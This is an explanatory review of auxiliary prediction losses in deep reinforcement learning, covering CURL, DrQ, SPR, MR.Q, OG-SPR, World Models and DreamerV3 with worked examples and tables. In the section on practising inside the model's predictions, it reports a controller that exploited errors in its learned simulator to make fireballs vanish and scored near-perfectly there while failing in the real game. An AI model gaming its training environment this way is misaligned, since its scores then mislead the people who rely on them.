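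Gradient conflicts are common in recent systems. *CORD* (2026) reports negative cosines between the two gradients in 48.2% of 2,741 batches when a small language model learned a shopping task from both reward and a teacher. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026), a loss that guides a robot network's attention conflicted with the loss on its actions in 11,152 of 20,000 steps. Two unrelated gradients would have a negative cosine about half the time, so these counts matter less than how strongly the gradients conflict and whether training suffers. In the robot study, the loss spiked and training became unstable until the researchers removed the conflicting part of the gradient.

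### Describing the agent's state in words

In two 2026 studies, researchers tried to avoid the problem by choosing targets close to the task. Nasir and colleagues trained an agent to predict a short text about its own situation and tested it on 60 grid puzzles of four kinds, with ten seeds each. They compared it with the same Transformer trained by PPO without the text.

Both agents solved the easiest puzzles, in which the goal object is already on the grid. In the second group, the agent must first create the object by bringing others together, and the agent with the text loss did better on all 15 puzzles. The third group also requires placing one object beside another. The agent with the text loss did better on about 40% of these puzzles, and neither agent could solve the rest. Both failed on the hardest group, which requires lining up objects at an intermediate step. Descriptions of the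 current state give the encoder plenty to learn from, but they provide no reward when the agent never completes the required sequence of actions.

The team then removed parts of the text. On one puzzle from the second group, an agent that predicted only its goal and next subgoal earned a return of about 0.1, little better than plain PPO, while one that predicted only its position and the effect of its last action did well. Position and progress may train the encoder better because they change from step to step, while the goal stays the same all episode. The full text also kept the effective rank of the features from collapsing. Nasir and colleagues ran these tests on only a few puzzles, and the best combination varied from puzzle to puzzle.

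### Taking targets from the test of success

Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, derive the targets from the definition of success. Their agent learns to predict how features will change, then plans by choosing the actions whose predicted outcome is closest to the features of a goal image. It is not a policy trained by reward, but the question of which facts the features must contain is the same.

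In one task, a robot arm stacks cubes, and an attempt succeeds if the cube ends within 4 cm of its target and the hand within 2 cm. A linear probe that read the hand's position from the network's features had a typical error of 3.2 cm, so the features were too imprecise to distinguish success from failure. An auxiliary loss that trained a linear head to output the hand's position cut the error to 0.14 cm.

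Predicting both the hand and the cube raised the success rate from 30.1% to 35.2% over 2,000 attempts. On three other manipulation tasks, the best choice of targets added between 3 and 4 percentage points. Predicting something that does not affect success, such as the hand's position when success depends only on the block, made no significant difference. Each result comes from a single training run. On the stacking task, gains ranged from 1.4 to 11.4 points across five runs that predicted both targets with different weights and seeds.

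A second system already received the hand's position as an input, but training it to predict that position also raised its success rate on the stacking task, by 7.1 points with one encoder and 3.6 with a larger one. Similarly, depth was more useful to Mirowski and colleagues' agent as a prediction target than as an input.

Choosing only some of the relevant targets could make the agent worse at part of its task. With the hand as the only target, the stacking agent improved by 5.9 points on attempts where it only had to move its hand, but dropped by 8.2 points on attempts where it also had to move the cube. With the cube as the only target, the pattern reversed. After training on the cube alone, a probe could read the hand's position more accurately than before, but the agent became worse at moving its hand to the right place. This contradicts the obvious explanation that the features lost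 information about whatever the auxiliary loss left out. Hara and Suzuki have not found the reason.

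## Learning features by contrast and by predicting future features

Depth maps, hand positions and descriptions of the agent's state have to come from a sensor or simulator. The agent's own camera images are always available, and the simplest way to use them is to train the network to reproduce or predict their pixels. But a network trained with such a loss can miss small but important objects, such as the apples in Jaderberg and colleagues' mazes.

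Suppose a frame has 84 by 84 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A white ball covers 4 pixels of a black area, and a textured wall covers half the frame. Leaving out the ball adds 4 to a network's squared error, while getting each of the 3,528 wall pixels wrong by 0.05 adds 8.8. Training to minimize pixel error can therefore favor accuracy on the wall over showing the ball, even if only the ball affects the score.

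Many designers have turned to losses that compare features instead of pixels. The encoder computes a list of numbers for each frame, and the loss compares these lists, so the network can leave out details such as the texture of a wall. But the encoder also helps produce the targets, so it could make them easy to predict by giving every frame the same features.

### Matching two views of the same moment

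A contrastive loss, the kind that trained the 1,000-layer networks, prevents this by training the network to tell observations apart. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, added one to Soft Actor-Critic for robot control and to a version of Rainbow for Atari. The training program takes a batch of stored observations, each a stack of three or four successive frames, and makes two random crops of each. All frames in a stack get the same crop, which preserves the motion between them. The encoder turns one crop into a list of features called the query, q. A slowly updated copy of the encoder turns the other crop into a key, k. The network then has to find the key that came from the same observation as the query:

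L = −log [ exp(qᵀWk₊) / Σᵢ exp(qᵀWkᵢ) ]

Here k₊ is the matching key, the sum runs over all keys in the batch, and W is a learned weight matrix for comparing features. Each observation in the batch serves as its own class.

Suppose the batch has three observations with two features each, and W leaves the features unchanged. The first query is (2, 0), its matching key is (1, 0), and the other keys are (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). The scores are 2, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the loss is 0.41. A gradient step moves the query in the direction (0.21, −0.33). This raises the first feature, which the query shares with its matching key, and lowers the second, which the other two keys have in common.

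Giving every observation the same features is a poor solution because it would make all three scores equal and the loss 1.10. CURL's robot-control agents use batches of 512, so finding the right key can provide up to 9 bits of information per observation, with or without a reward. Not all of this information is useful, because the loss trains the encoder to separate neighbouring moments in an episode even when they call for the same action.

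Srinivas and colleagues tested CURL on six simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, each with a maximum score of 1,000. After 100,000 steps, its median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, an agent with a learned world model. On Atari 100k the gain was small, with a median human-normalised score of 17.5% compared with 16.1% for the same version of Rainbow without the loss.

In another test, they blocked the reward gradients before the convolutional layers, so only the contrastive loss trained those layers. The agents still learned near-optimal behaviour on most of the robot tasks, although the running cheetah did much worse. So for many of these tasks, the agents did not need reward to learn visual features.

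### Image crops without the extra loss

CURL both added a loss and gave the reinforcement learning algorithm randomly cropped images. In the same month, two groups tested the effect of altered images alone.

*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced RAD, which randomly alters the training images and leaves the algorithm unchanged. The team, which included all three of CURL's designers, compared ten kinds of alteration, such as rotation and colour changes, and found that crops and shifts helped most.

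Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, proposed DrQ, which shifts each image by up to four pixels in each direction. One stored observation then has 81 possible versions, all with practically the same value. DrQ also averages its bootstrapped target over K random shifts of the next observation:

y = r + γ × (1/K) Σₖ Q(s′ₖ, a′ₖ)

Here s′ₖ is the k-th shifted version of the next observation, and a′ₖ is the action the policy chooses for it. With K = 2, the target is less noisy than one based on a single version. DrQ then trains the value estimates for two shifted versions of the current observation towards this shared target.

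The table shows average scores after 100,000 steps. The agent in the last column receives exact measurements of the body instead of images. DrQ's scores come from Kostrikov and colleagues, and the rest come from Laskin and colleagues.

| Task | Soft Actor-Critic, images | CURL | RAD | DrQ | Soft Actor-Critic, measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger spin | 224 | 767 | 856 | 901 | 811 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 200 | 582 | 828 | 759 | 835 |
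| Reacher easy | 136 | 538 | 826 | 601 | 746 |
| Cheetah run | 130 | 299 | 447 | 344 | 616 |
| Walker walk | 127 | 403 | 504 | 612 | 891 |
| Cup catch | 97 | 769 | 840 | 913 | 746 |

DrQ and RAD both beat CURL on all six tasks, although some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. After 500,000 steps, the gap had almost closed on every task except the running cheetah, where CURL scored 518, DrQ 660 and RAD 728. Most of CURL's advantage over plain Soft Actor-Critic therefore probably came from the crops.

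The contrastive loss also helped, however. In a later version of their paper, Srinivas and colleagues gave Soft Actor-Critic uncropped images and used crops only in the contrastive loss. This doubled the average score of plain Soft Actor-Critic after 500,000 steps, and using crops for both raised the score further. The contrastive loss and cropped inputs can each teach the encoder to ignore small shifts of the image, so their benefits overlap.

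Srinivas and colleagues also replied to the two studies. They agreed that altered images alone would probably work better when rewards are plentiful, because every update then serves the task. But without rewards, a contrastive loss can still train the encoder, while altered images alone cannot. The DrQ experiments did little to test this case. Kostrikov and colleagues left out several tasks with sparse rewards because they said these would require changes to Soft Actor-Critic. Dreamer outperformed DrQ on a sparse version of cartpole that they did include.

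### Larger encoders and altered images

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested whether a larger encoder helps. They trained Soft Actor-Critic on three tasks with encoders from five earlier agents, ranging from 220,000 to 2.4 million weights. With ordinary images, scores fell as the number of weights rose. With shifted images, all the encoders did about equally well, and better than they had with ordinary images.

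They concluded that the larger encoders had overfitted. That is plausible, since an agent sees few images early in training and randomly shifting images is a standard remedy for overfitting. But the encoders differed in design as well as size, and shifts could also help by making value estimates less noisy. Overfitting did not explain why Bjorck and colleagues' larger heads failed, but their experiment left the encoder unchanged. With shifted images, the larger encoders in the DrQ test no longer performed worse than smaller ones, but they did not perform better either.

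*Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) introduced DrQ-v2, an improved version of DrQ. By then, according to the paper, such alterations, called image augmentation, had become an essential part of several agents that learn from pixels. Any new auxiliary loss then had to improve on augmentation, which was much harder than improving on an agent trained with unaltered images.

### Predicting the agent's own future features

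CURL compares two views of the same moment, so its loss does not depend on what an action does. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, trained their agent, SPR, to predict the features of future frames. They added this loss to Rainbow, with a weight of 2. Each update has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the current observation into features.
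2. A small network called the transition model takes these features and the action the agent took, and outputs predicted features for the next step. It repeats this with its own output until it has predicted five steps ahead.
3. A copy of the encoder turns each of the five observations that really followed into target features.
4. Further layers shorten both lists, and the loss compares their directions.

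The loss is the negative sum of five cosines:

L_SPR = −Σₖ (ŷₖ · yₖ) / (‖ŷₖ‖ ‖yₖ‖)

Here ŷₖ is the prediction for k steps ahead and yₖ is the target. If the prediction is (3, 4) and the target is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If the target is instead (6, 8), the cosine is 1, because the cosine depends only on direction.

The copy's weights, θ_copy, follow the encoder's weights, θ:

θ_copy ← τ θ_copy + (1 − τ) θ

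With τ at 0.99, the copy moves 1% of the way towards the encoder at each update, so it needs 69 updates to cover half of a sudden change. The loss gradient trains the encoder and the transition model but not the copy.

Because the targets depend on the network's own weights, they change during training, as bootstrapped value targets do. But each target also depends on a new observation, so the agent gets fresh information at every step, even if it never finds a reward. Working with features is also fast. Training and testing SPR on one game took about 4.6 hours, compared with roughly 500 for SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict pixels and practises on the predicted frames.

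### How features collapse, and what prevents it

SPR's loss does not require the encoder to tell different frames apart, so useless features can minimize it. If the encoder gives every frame the same features, the transition model can repeat them, and every prediction is right.

A simplified version with one feature shows how training can get there. Suppose an agent moves at random between two rooms, so that it is equally likely to be in either one next, whichever it is in now. The feature is 2 in the first room and 1 in the second. The predictor multiplies the current value x by a number t to estimate the next value x′, and the loss is the average squared error:

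L = average of (t x − x′)²

The best t is 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.475. Halving both features cuts the loss to 0.119, although the prediction is no better relative to their size. If the gradient reaches x′ as well as x, training can keep lowering the loss by shrinking both features until they are zero.

Stopping the gradient means treating x′ as a fixed number, as if it were a label. Only x then changes:

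change in x ∝ −t (t x − x′)

Multiplying the change by x and averaging over all the moves shows how this affects the size of the features. The result is proportional to the average of x(t x − x′), and the best t is the value that makes this average zero. So for small steps, the sum of the squared features stays the same. In the example, the 2 falls and the 1 rises twice as fast, which keeps the sum of their squares at 5.

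A single feature can still become constant, and here it ends at about 1.58 in both rooms. With several features, the same calculation shows that the sums of products between features also stay fixed. Features that start independent therefore stay independent, so at most one direction among them can be constant across all states.

Tang and others (2022) proved this result in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, assuming small steps and a predictor that is always optimal for the current features. Ni and others (2024) showed that in linear models, a slow copy also protects against collapse because it blocks the gradient to the targets too.

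The theory also identifies which features self-prediction learns. As Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *R2R2*, summarise it, they are the leading eigenvectors of the transition matrix P, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. An eigenvector is a feature whose expected next value is a fixed multiple of its present value:

E[x′ | s] = μ x(s)

The leading features are those with the largest μ. A constant feature has a μ of 1, and an agent's position in a large maze has a μ close to 1 because it changes little from step to step. In the two-room example, the current room gives no information about the next one, so the difference between the rooms has a μ of zero and training erases it.

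### Which parts of SPR matter

SPR's median score on Atari 100k was 41.5%, the best at the time, and its mean was 70.4%. Schwarzer and colleagues changed one part of SPR at a time to find out what produced these scores. All the versions in the table use the same image augmentation.

| Version | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 34.6% | 48.0% |
| Predicts another view of the same frame | 27.1% | 50.7% |
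| Predicts one step ahead | 30.1% | 57.0% |
| SPR, predicts five steps ahead | 41.5% | 70.4% |
| SPR without a stopped gradient | 27.8% | 51.5% |
| SPR with squared error instead of cosines | 4.0% | 4.7% |
| SPR without the layers that shorten the lists | 17.1% | 43.7% |
| Contrastive loss, five steps ahead | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Predicting several steps ahead was essential, since predicting only one raised the mean score but lowered the median. A contrastive version that also looked five steps ahead barely raised the mean and halved the median, which supports the view that CURL's gains came mostly from cropping the input images.

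Letting gradients pass through the targets removed most of the benefit. The features did not collapse completely, perhaps because the reward loss also trained the encoder, and it requires features that differ between states. The copy of the encoder that produced the targets did not have to update slowly, though. With augmentation, SPR worked best with τ at zero, which makes the copy identical to the encoder.

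The squared-error version barely learned, so a stopped gradient does not guarantee good features when the theory's simplifying assumptions don't hold. Shrinking the features reduces a squared error but leaves a cosine unchanged, which may be why cosine losses are safer. However, several later agents learn well with squared error, so the outcome must also depend on other parts of the design.

Removing the layers that shorten the lists also hurt performance, but Schwarzer and colleagues suggest different reasons. One is that SPR's prediction loss then trained far fewer weights. The loss normally passes through the first layer of the value head, which holds a large share of the network's weights. Without that route, it trained only the convolutional encoder, which has about 80,000 of the agent's three to four million weights. The other is that making features insensitive to shifts so early in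 the network may discard useful detail.

### What the loss adds to augmentation

SPR also worked without augmentation, raising the median from 20.4% to 30.7% and the mean from 24.0% to 46.3%. The loss alone added 22 points to the mean, augmentation alone added 24, and the two together added 46, so their benefits did not overlap. The corresponding gains in the median were 10, 14 and 21 points, which indicates partial overlap.

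The median depends on the few games near the middle of the ranking, as Schwarzer and colleagues point out, and a single game can move the mean. Up N Down alone accounts for about 7 of the 24 points that augmentation added to SPR's mean. Still, SPR beat DrQ on 23 of the 26 games.

In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li and others (2022) tested many self-supervised losses in a framework based on CURL. With the same data and augmentation, neither the losses nor combinations of them found by an automated search meaningfully improved on augmentation alone. No single loss or kind of augmentation was best in every environment.

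Li and others' results make it hard to claim that self-supervised losses help in general, but they do not negate SPR's gains on Atari. Song and colleagues provide better evidence that self-prediction helps apart from image augmentation. They found that it still helped agents that receive measurements of a robot's body instead of images, where there is nothing to shift or crop.

### Distracting backgrounds

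The choice between predicting pixels and predicting features should matter most when much of the image is irrelevant. Suppose a robot moves in front of a screen showing random static. Errors that no network can remove will dominate a pixel loss. Self-prediction can ignore the static, because the static in one frame doesn't help predict the next and so has a μ of zero.

Self-prediction favours what is predictable, which is often but not always what matters to the task. If the screen shows a smoothly moving film, which is predictable and has a μ close to 1, self-prediction may learn features for it even though the film has no effect on the reward. A brief flash that signals a reward could be lost because it is hard to predict from earlier frames.

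*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker and others, 2024) analysed self-prediction and reconstruction losses, with and without distractions, in linear models and then in neural networks. It found that self-prediction helps when added to value learning, while reconstruction can produce better features when no other loss trains the encoder. One reason may be that the value loss supplies features that self-prediction misses.

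This could help explain why reconstruction did poorly when trained alongside the reward loss in Jaderberg and colleagues' mazes, but not why the same combination worked in Soft Actor-Critic.

### Training features by reward prediction and self-prediction

MR.Q, an agent that Fujimoto and others introduced in 2025, deals with the missing flash by making reward one of the prediction targets. Its encoder first turns the observation into state features, then combines them with the action to produce state-action features. From these it predicts the reward, the next state features and whether the episode will end. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolation*, give its loss as:

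L = λ₁ L_reward + λ₂ L_dynamics + λ₃ L_termination

The value and policy networks use the encoder's features but do not train them. The encoder therefore learns from reward as a label for each step, much as in UNREAL's reward prediction, rather than from bootstrapped value targets. This avoids the moving targets that Sokar and colleagues blamed for dormant neurons, although the targets for the next features still move.

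*Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared MR.Q with other agents on 28 robot tasks with camera images. After 500,000 steps, MR.Q averaged 599. DrQ-v2, which relies on augmentation and has no auxiliary loss, averaged 510, and the world-model agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 averaged 536 and 485. MR.Q also uses augmented images, but it differs from DrQ-v2 in more than its encoder loss, so the 89-point gap does not measure the effect of that loss alone.

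Features trained this way do not improve every agent. Zhao and colleagues added an MR.Q-style encoder to Soft Actor-Critic and tested it on 18 walking and manipulation tasks with eight seeds each. The encoder's features lowered the scores of agents with plain networks, particularly on the walking tasks, but substantially raised the scores of agents with SimBa networks.

Zhao and colleagues next gave the actor and critic the original observation and action alongside the learned features, which raised scores by a further 25% on walking tasks and 12% on manipulation. These original inputs stay the same while the encoder changes, and they retain any information the encoder leaves out. The same change made no clear difference in plain Soft Actor-Critic. A good prediction loss therefore does not replace the architectural fixes, and may need them to be useful.

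### Keeping features from duplicating one another

Stopping the gradient prevents total collapse in theory, but part of the feature space can still go unused. Song and colleagues studied TD7, a self-predicting agent for robot control, using 20 updates per step of experience instead of one. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, the smaller singular values of TD7's features dropped to almost zero. This is a partial form of the rank collapse that Kumar and colleagues found in DQN.

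Their method, R2R2, adds two penalties to the self-prediction loss. One applies when a feature varies too little across a batch. The other applies when two features rise and fall together:

L_RR = 1/(d(d − 1)) × Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

C_ij = 1/(N − 1) × Σ_b z_bi z_bj

Here z_bi is feature i for example b, N is the number of examples in the batch, and d is the number of features. If one feature is a copy of another, their products are all positive and C_ij is large. If the two are unrelated and at least one averages zero, positive and negative products tend to cancel.

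Similar penalties in computer vision first subtract each feature's mean. Song and colleagues skip this step because it would remove the constant feature, which is the leading eigenvector in the theory. This reason is not fully convincing, since a constant feature cannot distinguish one state from another and, as they acknowledge, the network's bias weights could in principle restore it. But subtracting the mean lowered the score on the one task where they tested it, a trotting dog. On the same task, removing the penalty on overlapping features hurt more than removing the penalty on low variation.

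The next table gives average scores over 11 robot tasks with 20 updates per step. Each agent's scores are relative to its own basic version with one update per step, so they can't be compared between agents.

| Agent | Basic version | With self-prediction | With self-prediction and R2R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD7 | – | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| TD7 with layer normalisation | – | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| SimbaV2 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.38 |

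TD7 always includes self-prediction, so its effect can be measured only on SimbaV2. Adding it to SimbaV2 raised the score from 1.20 to 1.34, and from 1.00 to 1.16 with one update per step. The version with self-prediction also had an extra encoder, so some of the gain could come from the additional weights. R2R2 added much less to SimbaV2 than to TD7, and its 0.04 gain on SimbaV2 is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. SimbaV2 already keeps its weights and features at a fixed length, which may prevent some of the damage that R2R2 is meant to prevent.

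A higher effective rank was not always better. With one update per step, R2R2 lowered TD7's effective rank on the standing task from about 76 to 65 (by a measure similar to Kumar and colleagues'), while TD7's average score across all tasks rose slightly. With 20 updates per step, R2R2 kept more of the smaller singular values. An agent can apparently have too many features as well as too few, and the number of updates affects which problem it has.

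### Bringing back the next frame

Liu and colleagues returned to predicting pixels, but alongside self-prediction. Their agent, OG-SPR, predicts its own features five steps ahead, the next frame, and the sum of rewards over the next few steps. Predicting the next frame ties the features to what the agent will see, and the short sum of rewards provides a value target without bootstrapping. Unlike MR.Q, OG-SPR also trains its encoder with the ordinary value loss.

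All these losses affect the same features, so OG-SPR uses two small linear layers, called adapters, to shield the shared features from the self-prediction loss. One follows the image encoder, and the other follows the layers that combine state and action. The self-prediction loss compares the adapters' outputs, so the shared state-action features only have to contain the information needed to predict the future features, not match them.

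The table shows the effect of removing each part, averaged over the 28 tasks. A relative score is the score on a task divided by DrQ-v2's score on it, after subtracting the score of random play from both. The interquartile mean is the average after leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores.

| Version | Mean score | Mean relative score | Interquartile mean of relative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
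| OG-SPR | 626 | 5.05 | 1.61 |
| Without self-prediction | 608 | 2.62 | 1.26 |
| Without next-frame prediction | 615 | 4.29 | 1.63 |
| Without short-term reward prediction | 613 | 4.60 | 1.59 |
| All losses, no adapters | 597 | 3.73 | 1.39 |
| MR.Q | 599 | 2.84 | 1.29 |

Of the three prediction losses, self-prediction contributed most on every measure. Next-frame prediction raised both means but not the interquartile mean, so its benefit seems to come from a few tasks. Removing the adapters lowered the mean score more than removing self-prediction did, which suggests that a useful loss can do harm if it constrains the shared features too tightly.

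The mean relative score exaggerates some of these differences because DrQ-v2 scores almost nothing on the hardest tasks. On humanoid walking, for example, OG-SPR scored 15 out of 1,000 after 500,000 steps and DrQ-v2 scored 2, so the ratio is large even though neither agent had learned to walk. After 2 million steps, OG-SPR had a more substantial advantage, scoring 316 on this task compared with 48 for MR.Q.

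To see what the network learned from each loss, Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the robot's joint measurements from the features. Probes generally predicted the robot's present state more accurately for agents trained with only self-prediction, while they predicted its next state more accurately for agents trained with only next-frame prediction. OG-SPR nearly matched the better of these agents on the present state and usually fell between the two on the next state.

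Progress on Atari 100k has been less clear. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the mean human-normalised score was 66% for SPR, 81% for OG-SPR and 90% for MR.Q. On the interquartile mean, which is less affected by a few very high scores, the order was reversed, with SPR at 43%, OG-SPR at 42% and MR.Q at 40%.

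## A large world model trained by prediction and a small controller trained by reward

MR.Q's policy and value networks use features that they do not train. Ha and Schmidhuber had taken this separation much further in 2018. They trained 99.98% of their car-racing agent's weights by prediction and used reward to train only the 867 weights that choose the actions.

### From a frame to an action

The game shows a car from above on a track that changes every episode. The agent loses 0.1 points per frame and earns points for each new piece of track it reaches. It receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and sets the steering, accelerator and brake. Each frame passes through three parts:

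1. The compressor, a variational autoencoder with 4,348,547 weights, has an encoder that turns the frame into a code z of 32 numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the frame from z. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number and draws z at random from that range. An extra loss term keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, which makes the agent more tolerant of slightly wrong codes.
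2. The recurrent predictor has 422,368 weights. It keeps a memory h of 256 numbers, which it updates from the latest code and action, and it predicts the next code. Because the future is uncertain, it outputs a mixture of five bell curves for each number in the code instead of a single guess.
3. The controller is linear. It multiplies z and h by a table of weights W and adds a constant b for each action:

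a = W [z h] + b

With three actions, 288 inputs and one constant per action, the controller has 3 × 289 = 867 weights.

Much of this agent is needed only for training. *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models* (Risi and Stanley, 2019) reports that 3,592,803 of the compressor's weights are in the decoder, which is not used to drive the car. The predictor's output layer is not used for driving either. Based on the layer sizes, only about 1.06 million weights help to choose an action.

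Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. They trained the compressor to reproduce the frames, then the predictor to predict the compressor's codes, and finally the controller to drive. The compressor and the predictor each took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor.

### How CMA-ES trains the controller

The controller learned by CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. This method keeps a bell-shaped cloud of possible weights and draws a set of candidates from it in every generation:

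wᵢ = m + σ εᵢ, with εᵢ drawn from N(0, C)

Here wᵢ is one candidate's full list of weights, m is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall size, and C is the covariance matrix, which sets its shape. The program plays episodes with every candidate and moves m towards those with the highest scores. It also stretches the cloud in directions that have recently improved the scores. For example, if raising two steering weights together works best, the program adjusts C so that new candidates are more likely to raise both.

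Learning the shape of the cloud makes the search efficient, but it limits how many weights the method can handle. For d weights, C contains d(d + 1)/2 different numbers, which is 376,278 for the controller and about 89 billion for the recurrent predictor. The usual way of drawing candidates also requires a calculation on C in which the number of operations grows with d³. And the method has to estimate all of C from a modest number of scores, 64 per generation in this experiment.

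Training the controller's 867 weights to average 900 points took about 1.8 million episodes, because the search ran for 1,800 generations and every candidate in each generation drove 16 episodes. The world model's 4.8 million weights needed only 10,000 episodes. This shows how much more a predictor learns from each episode than a search method that receives only the final score. The comparison is weaker evidence about policy gradients, which use backpropagation.

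### The car-racing scores

The task counts as solved when an agent averages 900 points over 100 consecutive tracks. Ha and Schmidhuber compared their agent with earlier results and with two versions without the recurrent part. The figures after ± show the spread across tracks.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| DQN | 343 ± 18 |
| A3C, continuous actions | 591 ± 45 |
| A3C, discrete actions | 652 ± 10 |
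| Best agent on the public leaderboard | 838 ± 11 |
| Compressor and linear controller | 632 ± 251 |
| Compressor and controller with a hidden layer | 788 ± 141 |
| Compressor, recurrent predictor and linear controller | 906 ± 21 |

With the compressor alone, the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. Adding a hidden layer gave the controller 1,443 weights, more than the full agent's 867, but this version still scored much lower than the full agent. So the full agent's advantage did not come from a larger controller.

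The comparison with DQN and A3C is weaker evidence, because those scores came from other projects with different image processing and training, and none of them trained Ha and Schmidhuber's network on reward alone. Risi and Stanley also list a 2018 DQN agent that scored 893 ± 41 with dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting by switching off random units during training. An agent trained by reward could therefore come close to 906 without a world model.

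### Does the predictor need training?

Ha and Schmidhuber attributed the rise from 632 to 906 to prediction. To forecast the next code, the memory h has to hold information about what is coming, which the controller can use to react in time to a bend.

Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan (2018), in *Reproducing "World Models"*, tested whether the recurrent network needs training by rebuilding the agent and leaving that network at its random starting weights. The agent scored 860 ± 120 with a trained network and 870 ± 120 with an untrained one. They suggest that the controller mainly needed to know things like the car's speed, which a single frame does not show. Even a random recurrent network mixes the codes for successive frames in its memory, and a linear controller can apparently extract enough information from that mixture.

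On this task, the agent needed a memory but gained nothing measurable from training it to predict. The test could have missed a small benefit, since Tallec and colleagues did not reach 906 even with the trained predictor, which they attribute to a smaller CMA-ES run. Their predictor also learned the easy part of the game's dynamics quickly but mostly missed long-term effects, so a better one might have helped more. The compressor was trained in both versions, so the comparison does not measure its importance.

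### Evolving all the weights on reward

Risi and Stanley asked whether the agent's parts needed to be trained separately. They kept the same encoder, recurrent network and controller, about 1.14 million weights in total, and trained them all together on the driving score. They did not train the encoder to reproduce frames or the recurrent network to predict them.

A simple genetic algorithm evolved a population of 200 agents. In each generation, the better half survived and produced copies with small random changes to their weights. Changing one of the three parts at a time eventually worked better than changing all of them together. After 1,000 generations the best agent scored 888 ± 66, and after 200 more with smaller changes it scored 903 ± 72, which solves the task. Its driving was less consistent than the original agent's.

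This took roughly 320,000 episodes, based on the population size and the number of repeated tests. That is less than a fifth of the number CMA-ES used for the 867-weight controller, but the two runs differ too much for a fair comparison, partly because CMA-ES tested each candidate on 16 tracks. Still, the larger number of weights did not make learning from reward impractical.

When the genetic algorithm trained only the controller and left the encoder and recurrent network with random weights, the agent did not learn to drive. In Tallec and colleagues' test, a random recurrent network was enough when the encoder had been trained. Together, these results suggest that the controller needed good visual features, and that either prediction or reward could produce them. The search methods differed, so this is not a controlled comparison.

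For this task, these results undercut Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation. A method that cannot work out which weights contributed to the score still trained a network of about a million weights from reward alone. The search may have been easy because few independent directions in weight space affect the score in a simple driving game. A million weights is also the top of the range that Ha and Schmidhuber considered typical, so the result is weak evidence about networks a hundred times larger.

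Results on a harder task fit the explanation better. *Deep Innovation Protection* (2020) reports that a simple genetic algorithm failed on Take Cover, a three-dimensional game where the agent dodges fireballs. One difficulty is that a useful change to the encoder can lower the score until the controller adapts to the new features. The paper's method temporarily protects agents with such changes from elimination, and it solved the game. Assigning credit between the parts was therefore an obstacle, but a better search method could overcome it without a prediction loss.

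### Practising inside the model's predictions

Take Cover was also the second task in the 2018 study, where the world model had a larger role. The predictor learned to predict both the next code and whether the agent would die, so it could replace the game. The controller chose an action, the predictor supplied the next code, and the episode continued until the predictor predicted death. The controller had 1,088 weights and trained entirely on these simulated episodes.

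The controller's score was the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counted as solving the task. In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which worked in the real game. The controller could read the predictor's whole memory, which made such errors in the simulation easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

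They reduced the problem by making the simulation more random. To choose between the bell curves in the predictor's mixture, the program raises each curve's weight to the power 1/τ, where τ is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a curve that leads to a new fireball has a weight of 0.1 and the alternative has 0.9. With τ at 1.15, the fireball's weight rises to 0.13. With τ at 0.5 it falls to 0.012, and with τ at 0.1 it falls to about one in 3.5 billion, so the monsters practically never fire.

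| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

The controllers with nearly perfect scores in the simulation did no better than random play in the real game. Simulated scores alone could not show whether a controller was playing well or exploiting the simulation's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber compared the temperatures by testing each controller in the real game, so choosing the best temperature still required some real experience. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent beat the leaderboard's best score of 820 without having trained in the real game.

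### Which losses train which part of Dreamer

The Dreamer agents kept the idea of practising inside a world model but changed how the parts learn. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. Its encoder and recurrent network learn together, on experience that the agent keeps collecting as it improves. The loss has three terms:

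L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred measures errors in reconstructing the frame, predicting the reward and predicting whether the episode will continue. The other two terms compare two sets of probabilities for the current code. The encoder computes q after seeing the frame, and the recurrent network predicts p without seeing it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart they are:

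KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q / p)

The divergence between the code and the prediction is zero when they match. L_dyn moves the prediction towards the code, and L_rep, with a tenth of the weight, moves the code towards the prediction. Minimizing these terms could make the codes predictable by removing their information. To discourage this, training ignores either term when its divergence is below 1.44 bits.

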